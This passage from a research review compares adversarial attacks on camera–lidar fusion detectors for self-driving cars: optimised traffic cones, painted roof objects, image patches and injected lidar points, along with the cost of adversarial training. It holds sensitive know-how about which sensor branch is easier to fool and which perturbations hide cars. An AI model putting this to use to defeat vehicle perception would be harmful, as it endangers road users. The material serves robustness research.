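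Relying on earlier frames is also a weakness. The module can't predict a car that has just driven into view, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, so for that car it depends on the attacked frame. Average scores barely reflect such cases because most objects were already visible a moment earlier. An object standing at the roadside, like the one in the SABER test, would corrupt every frame in which it appears and leave the module without clean earlier frames. RESBev's tests included no such object, and their attacks changed only the camera images.

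The module takes little compute to run. Adding it to BEVFormer raised the number of weights from 69.1 to 83.8 million and lowered the speed from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second.

### What it would cost to train a recent fusion detector

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have adversarially trained BEVFusion, TransFusion or DeepInteraction itself. RESBev comes closest, but it trains only the added module. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues (not the SABER group) list the fragility of multimodal fusion among the challenges researchers have overlooked.

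Computation is an obvious obstacle. If a share f of the training frames gets a fresh attack of K steps, training takes about

$$1 + fK$$

times as long as usual.

The SABER experiments allow a rough estimate in days. Optimising the object took ten passes over the nuScenes training frames on eight L40 GPUs, which came to 14.1 hours for BEVDet and 57.4 hours for the larger BEVFormer. One pass therefore took 1.4 or 5.7 hours. If adversarial training ran at the same speed for 20 epochs, it would take this long on the same machines:

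| Attack on every frame | Passes over the data | BEVDet | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.2 days | 4.8 days |
| 1 step | 40 | 2.4 days | 9.6 days |
| 5 steps | 120 | 7.1 days | 28.7 days |
| 10 steps | 220 | 12.9 days | 52.6 days |

These figures include the time to render the object, which a pixel attack would not need. But both detectors use only cameras, and a fusion detector would also have to process the point cloud at every step. Memory is also a limit, since even on 48-gigabyte GPUs the SABER group could fit only four objects per image for BEVDet and two for BEVFormer.

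Attacking the lidar branch is harder if it uses voxels, because gradients do not reflect a point's move from one voxel to the next. Cao and colleagues met the same difficulty in Apollo's lidar network and replaced the abrupt test of whether a point lies in a cell with a smooth approximation. At the sharpness setting they chose for the approximation, their attack succeeded in all 20 scenes, but it succeeded in only 75% of them when the setting was ten times lower and 60% when it was ten times higher. A similar approximation could supply the missing gradients during training.

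Training time does not explain why nobody has published even a light version. Fine-tuning for two epochs with a one-step attack on every frame takes four passes over the data, or about 6 hours at BEVDet's speed and 23 at BEVFormer's. Ten-step attacks would raise that to 31 hours at BEVDet's speed and a little over five days at BEVFormer's.

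## Why the lidar branch is the easier target in some detectors and the image branch in others

Neither sensor's branch is always the easier target. In AVOD, shifting lidar points did more harm than changing pixels, while painted roof objects fooled MMF mainly through the camera. These results come from different attacks on different detectors, so they don't show whether the attack or the detector made the difference. A 2026 comparison is more informative because it used the same kind of attack on two detectors and found opposite weak points. The format of the lidar data, the detector's reliance on each sensor, the realism of the attack and the perturbation budgets could all contribute, but no experiment has fully separated their effects.

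### One kind of traffic cone, two detectors

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed traffic cones that detectors miss. They modelled each cone as about 16,000 small flat discs, each with its own position, orientation, opacity and colour. Their program renders the camera image and calculates the lidar returns from the same model, so both sensors record the same object. It inserts the cone digitally into nuScenes scenes, 6.5 metres ahead of the car.

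The program fits a separate cone to each detector, starting from an ordinary one each time. It adjusts the colours by gradient descent, changing none by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shape, it tries 12 prepared deformations, none of which moves a disc by more than 10 centimetres, and keeps one that works well. It can't rely on gradients for the shape because some steps between the cone and the final detections are abrupt.

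The two fusion detectors are DeepInteraction and the BEVFusion model from the first section. Both combine the current lidar sweep with nine or ten earlier ones to get a denser point cloud, so the program calculates the cone's returns separately for each sweep.

To find out which sensor the attack worked through, Cui and colleagues combined one sensor's data for the adversarial cone with the other sensor's data for the ordinary cone. The score in the table is the highest confidence of any cone detection within a metre of the true position, averaged over scenes. A cone counts as hidden if the detector found it at first and its score then fell below 0.3.

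| Camera image | Lidar points | BEVFusion: score | BEVFusion: hidden | DeepInteraction: score | DeepInteraction: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 0.4434 | – | 0.5429 | – |
| adversarial | ordinary | 0.3717 | 44 of 180 | 0.0491 | 181 of 181 |
| ordinary | adversarial | 0.2411 | 116 of 180 | 0.3658 | 51 of 181 |
| adversarial | adversarial | 0.1801 | 148 of 180 | 0.0165 | 181 of 181 |

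BEVFusion's score fell by 46% with the adversarial lidar data and by 16% with the adversarial image. DeepInteraction's score fell by 33% with the lidar data and by 91% with the image. The scenes, the starting cone and the limits on colour and shape were the same, so the reversal must come from the detectors or from how well the optimisation worked on each.

The test replaced every lidar sweep but only the front camera's image. This difference can't explain the reversal, because it applied to both detectors. A cone straight ahead also hardly appears in the other cameras.

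A more serious gap is the lack of a control with randomly deformed cones. The researchers did run this kind of control for colour. Random recolouring that changed the cones' appearance about as much as the attack did not lower the scores, so the adversarial colours worked because of the optimisation. The adversarial deformation used against BEVFusion was slight, with the old and new surfaces less than a centimetre apart on average, so BEVFusion may be weak against any misshapen cone.

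### Roof objects and the image branch

The image branch was the weaker one in another fusion detector attacked with roof objects. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) put a coloured mesh on KITTI cars, much as Tu and colleagues did with MMF. They attacked EPNet, a 2020 fusion detector that adds image features to raw lidar points, and Frustum-PointNet, a 2018 detector that uses the sensors one after the other. In Frustum-PointNet, an image network first draws 2D boxes. The detector then extracts the lidar points behind each box, and a second network locates the car using only those points.

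The table shows the percentage of detected cars that each object hid.

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4 | 5.5 |
| Mesh optimised against the lidar only | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| Object optimised against the camera only | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Mesh optimised against both | 55.6 | 63.2 |

Against EPNet, a mesh with an optimised shape hid hardly more cars than a plain sphere. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the image features help the detector withstand attacks on the point cloud alone. They also note that EPNet, like the lidar-only PointRCNN, proposes many boxes for each car, which are hard to suppress at once. EPNet lost this robustness when the object was also painted.

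Optimising both shape and colour hid 15 percentage points more cars than optimising colour alone. A new shape also changes the camera image, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the lidar branch.

Frustum-PointNet is vulnerable to attacks on either sensor. A car without a 2D box never reaches the lidar stage, so fooling the image network is enough to hide a car. The lidar stage is also easy to fool, probably because it was trained on narrow cut-outs that contained little besides a car. The plain sphere lowered Frustum-PointNet's bird's-eye-view AP for moderately difficult cars from 85.1 to 51.5, while EPNet's fell only from 88.8 to 87.5.

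### Camera patches on six fusion detectors

Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera images with patches and left the point cloud intact. Their results therefore show how much damage an attacker can do through the image branch alone, but not which branch is weaker. The table gives the results for all six fusion detectors and a camera-only one. BEVFusion-MIT is the model from the first section, and BEVFusion-PKU is a different model also called BEVFusion.

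| Detector | Clean mAP, lidar only | Clean mAP, both sensors | Confidence in a car, without → with a patch on it | Scene mAP, without → with a patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | – | – | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
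| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | – | – | 0.955 → 0.095 | 0.519 → 0.514 |

How much cameras improve a detector on clean data is a poor predictor of how much a camera attack will harm it. Adding cameras raised DeepInteraction's clean mAP by only 0.007, yet the patch cut its confidence in the car by 83%. BEVFusion-MIT gained the most from its cameras, 0.088, and its confidence fell the least, by 69%. These differences in confidence loss are small and come from one target car in one recorded drive, so the ranking of the six detectors could easily change on other data. Even so, a detector can gain very little from its cameras on clean data and still fail badly when someone attacks them.

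The arithmetic of a fusion layer shows how this can happen. Suppose a fused feature c is a weighted sum of image features and lidar features. If an attack changes one image feature by Δ, the fused feature becomes

$$c' = c + w\,\Delta,$$

where w is the weight on that image feature. A small weight doesn't protect the detector if the attacker can make Δ large enough.

Attacks through the camera hurt DeepInteraction more than BEVFusion-MIT in both the patch and cone experiments. BEVFusion-MIT resisted the painted cone, but its image branch is not safe in general, since the patch on the road cut its mAP by more than a third.

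### AVOD follows the lidar, but image attacks still hide cars

AVOD shows most clearly that an attacker can exploit a sensor other than the one a detector relies on. Park and colleagues tested which sensor AVOD relies on by giving it mismatched data. They paired each photograph from 600 KITTI samples with each of the 600 point clouds, making 360,000 combinations. AVOD still drew correct boxes for 91% of the objects in the point cloud, although the photograph usually showed a different street.

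This test somewhat overstates how much AVOD has learned to rely on lidar. The detector discards every template box without lidar points, so it could not have used the image to detect a car where the lidar recorded nothing. Still, the result leaves little doubt that AVOD relies mostly on lidar.

Yet the same group hid 94% of 10,920 detected vehicles by changing only the photograph. Their program lowers the confidence of the highest-scoring box around a vehicle until the box disappears or another takes its place, then attacks the next one. It keeps the total change to the image small but sets no fixed limit. A single patch, resized to fit each vehicle, hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

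A hypothetical detector shows how both results can hold. It reports a car if 0.8 times the lidar reading plus 0.2 times the image reading exceeds 0.5. The lidar reading is 1. An unrelated photograph gives an image reading of 0, so the total is 0.8 and the detector still reports the car. An optimised photograph lowers the image reading to −2 and the total to 0.4, so the detector misses the car. AVOD averages the two sensors' features with equal weight, but training can make one sensor's features larger in magnitude, which has the same effect as unequal weights.

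Creating false cars was harder than hiding real ones. It worked in 89% of attempts but required changes to the image more than four times as large. Park and colleagues attribute this to AVOD's reliance on lidar, since an image attack has to create a car where the point cloud shows none.

Newer fusion detectors also depend more on lidar than on cameras when the input errors are random. Cheng and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the pixels or lidar points with random values, and corrupting the lidar did considerably more harm than corrupting the images. BEVFusion-MIT scores 0.576 mAP with lidar alone and 0.333 with cameras alone.

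In the cone experiment, BEVFusion's score for an ordinary cone dropped from 0.443 to 0.327 when the program left the cone out of the earlier lidar sweeps but kept the photograph unchanged. This suggests the detector's reliance on lidar contributed to its weakness in that experiment. But reliance can't be the whole explanation, because DeepInteraction also gets nearly all its clean accuracy from lidar, and it was far more vulnerable through the camera.

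Detectors that combine cameras with radar rely more on the camera, so the camera is their weak point. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found that heavy blur lowered the mAP of the detector CRN by 25%, while radar distance errors of 200% lowered it by 8%. Such detectors often look for objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match, which filters out many false points. The attacks were blur, lens distortion and simple radar errors, none of them optimised against the detectors, so the results are better evidence of which sensor the detectors rely on than of their worst-case robustness.

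### Fifteen centimetres in a grid and in a depth map

The format of the lidar data may also explain why AVOD's lidar branch is weak. AVOD uses a bird's-eye-view grid, while the YOLOv4 versions use a depth map. A shift of 0.15 metres, the limit that Wang and colleagues set for AVOD, affects the two formats differently.

Take a lidar point on the back of a car 30 metres ahead. AVOD's grid cells are 0.1 metres wide, and the example assumes a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, roughly that of KITTI's. The focal length f converts a sideways shift Δx at distance z into a shift in the image:

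$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,\Delta x}{z} = \frac{720 \times 0.15}{30} = 3.6 \text{ pixels}.$$

| Direction of the 0.15-metre shift | Bird's-eye-view grid | Depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | the point leaves its cell | the point moves 3.6 pixels and keeps its depth |
| Away from the sensor | the point leaves its cell | the point stays in about the same pixel and its depth rises by 0.5% |
| Upwards | the recorded height changes by up to 0.15 metres, or the point enters the next height slice | the point moves 3.6 pixels |

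The grid and the depth map differ most clearly when a point moves directly away from the sensor. A 15 cm shift in that direction is as large on the grid as a sideways one, but in the depth map it changes a single value from 30 to 30.15 metres.

A sideways shift of a lidar point is about the same size relative to a car in both formats. A car 1.6 metres wide covers 16 cells on the grid and about 38 pixels in the image, and the shift is about 9% of its width in each. The formats differ in how the area around the point is filled. Wang and colleagues fill each empty pixel of the depth map from the nearest measurement, so a point that moves sideways in the middle of a flat surface lands among pixels with nearly the same depth, and the depth channel hardly changes. Their software also shrinks each image to 640 pixels wide, which reduces the shift on KITTI to less than 2 pixels.

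A small movement can switch parts of the grid input on and off, because most cells at this distance contain few points. If a cell's only point moves into an empty neighbouring cell, the first cell's density value drops from log 2/log 16, or 0.25, to zero and its height value disappears, while the neighbour gains both values.

The depth map offers no such protection at the outline of an object, where a shift of a few pixels can replace the car's depth with that of a wall 20 metres behind it, or the reverse. The smoothing is also only inferred from how the software builds the map, and Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

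The comparison between AVOD and the YOLOv4 versions has another difference mixed into it, because AVOD predicts 3D boxes and the others predict 2D boxes. Suppose the attack moves all the points on a car by 0.15 metres along each of the three axes, and the detector places a perfect box around the moved points. For a car 3.9 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, the IoU with the true box is

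$$\frac{3.75 \times 1.45 \times 1.35}{2(3.9 \times 1.6 \times 1.5) - 3.75 \times 1.45 \times 1.35} \approx 0.65 .$$

At a threshold of 0.7, that counts as a miss, even though the detector processed its lidar data correctly. A 2D detector can still find the car's edges in the photograph, which a lidar attack leaves unchanged. AVOD's apparent weakness may therefore come as much from its task as from its grid. Training one detector with each lidar format, while keeping the kind of output the same, would separate the two effects.

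Using a bird's-eye view does not by itself make a detector's lidar branch weaker than its image branch. MMF, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction also use this view, yet the roof object fooled MMF mainly through its image branch. In the cone attacks, the lidar branch was the weaker one in one of the other two detectors, and the image branch was weaker in the other. At most, the bird's-eye view explains why a detector is sensitive to small shifts in lidar points, and shifting points is only one way to attack the lidar branch.

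### Shifts that no object could cause

The attack on AVOD's lidar could also move points in ways that no physical object could. An upward shift of 0.15 metres at a range of 30 metres changes a point's direction by about 0.29 degrees. KITTI's lidar beams are a third or half a degree apart vertically, so this shift usually puts the point between two beams, where the sensor never fires. The attack could also move neighbouring points in opposite directions, as if the surface had broken apart.

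A realistic attack, which would move points only along their own beams, could still harm AVOD's lidar branch. It would rule out sideways and upward movements but still allow shifts towards or away from the sensor. Such a shift changes the value in a depth map by half a per cent, but in a grid it moves the point to another cell. The gap between the formats could therefore grow. Nobody has tried such an attack on AVOD.

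An attack on MVX-Net, which attaches image features to lidar points, gives more direct evidence. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, added false points above KITTI cars and left the photographs unchanged. (This is a different group from the one behind the odd-one-out detector.) Their simulation follows the rules of a real lidar:

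- Each beam returns at most one point.
- Every point lies at one of the sensor's fixed vertical angles.
- All the points fall within a horizontal range of 10 degrees, about what current laser equipment can cover.

The program picks each point's direction at random and optimises only its distance along the beam. It hid 39 of 100 cars with 20 points and 99 with 200 points. A lidar attack can therefore place points only along the sensor's beams and still make a fusion detector miss cars, even when the camera image is intact.

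The roof mesh's points also lay along the lidar's beams, but through the lidar alone the mesh hid only 6% of cars from EPNet. One likely reason for the difference is that a solid object's points must lie on its surface, and the mesh had to fit in a box of about 1.2 cubic metres, while Yang and colleagues could place each point separately in a space of 13 cubic metres above the car. The detectors also differ. Yang and colleagues ran no control with randomly placed points, so some of the 99 cars may have gone undetected simply because there were 200 extra points above them.

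Injecting 200 well-aimed points would be far more than is feasible according to the *SoK* survey. Most attackers would find paint easier to use than lasers, regardless of which branch is weaker in a simulation.

### How much depends on the budgets

Part of the disagreement could come from the attack budgets alone, since pixel intensities and metres have no common scale. Results on AVOD suggest this. Wang and colleagues found the lidar branch weaker with an image budget of only 2 intensity levels. Park and colleagues set no fixed limit on the image, and their attack nearly always succeeded.

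Patch size matters just as much. In a driving simulator, a patch one metre square lowered DeepInteraction's confidence in a car 15 metres away by 78%. A patch half a metre square lowered it by only 4% at that distance, but by 79% at 5 metres. The same detector's image branch can therefore look robust or fragile depending on how many pixels the patch covers.

Budgets are a less convincing explanation for the opposite results with the traffic cones. Besides the limit of 0.4 for each colour value, Cui and colleagues tried a limit of 0.08. These figures are for colour changes alone, with the cone's shape unchanged:

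| Limit on each colour value | Fall in BEVFusion's score | Fall in DeepInteraction's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 15.1% | 75.6% |
| 0.40 | 17.1% | 94.8% |

Allowing colours to change five times as much made almost no difference to BEVFusion. Even with the smaller limit, colour did more than twice as much harm to DeepInteraction as the adversarial lidar data did. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the exact colour limit. A larger limit on the cone's shape might have made DeepInteraction's lidar branch look worse, however. The program also updated the colours only 20 times, so a longer optimisation might have found colours that fool BEVFusion.

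### Why training may leave the stronger dependence in place

Adversarial training could make a detector rely less on its weaker branch. Whether it does so probably depends on how well the detector can perform without that branch. This is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have measured how much a camera–lidar detector relies on each sensor before and after adversarial training.

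Suppose a 3D detector has a loss of 3 when an attack corrupts its lidar and a loss of 5 when it ignores lidar. Adversarial training would keep the detector dependent on lidar, because ignoring it would make the attack harmless but raise the loss. Training could then only make the lidar branch more robust to corrupted points. If the loss without lidar were 2, training would shift the detector towards the camera. Kim and Ghosh's linear model has the same limit, since it can rebalance only the information that both sensors record.

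Detectors with published figures lose much less accuracy without the camera than without the lidar. MMF's clean AP was less than two points lower without the camera. BEVFusion-MIT loses 0.088 mAP without its cameras and 0.331 without its lidar. If adversarial training teaches a detector to rely less on the sensor whose removal lowers accuracy less, it should work well against attacks through the image and poorly against attacks through the lidar.

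That would fit the two main results, since adversarial training removed most of MMF's missed detections but barely strengthened AVOD's lidar branch. Each result also has another possible explanation. The perturbations used to train AVOD may have been too large for it to learn from, and Tu and colleagues may have tested MMF with an object they had optimised before the training.

Another experiment on AVOD fits this explanation less well. Park and colleagues trained the detector against image attacks, using a method Zhang and Wang had developed for camera-only detectors. The share of vehicles that an image attack could hide fell from 94% to 63%, and the success rate for creating false objects fell from 89% to 51%. AVOD's AP on clean data also fell. The point cloud was intact, so a detector that had learned to rely on it should have detected far more of the vehicles under attack. Park and colleagues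 describe the training method as preliminary and think a better one might achieve more.

Some of the dependence is also built into the software, so training can't remove it. AVOD will always need lidar points before it evaluates a box, and Frustum-PointNet will always need a 2D box from the image network. Developers would have to change the design to fix this kind of weakness.

The substitution test from the cone experiment could show whether adversarial training shifts the weakness from one branch to the other. The developers would first have to optimise a new object against the trained detector. The test then takes only four runs of the detector per scene, one for each combination of ordinary or adversarial camera data with ordinary or adversarial lidar data.
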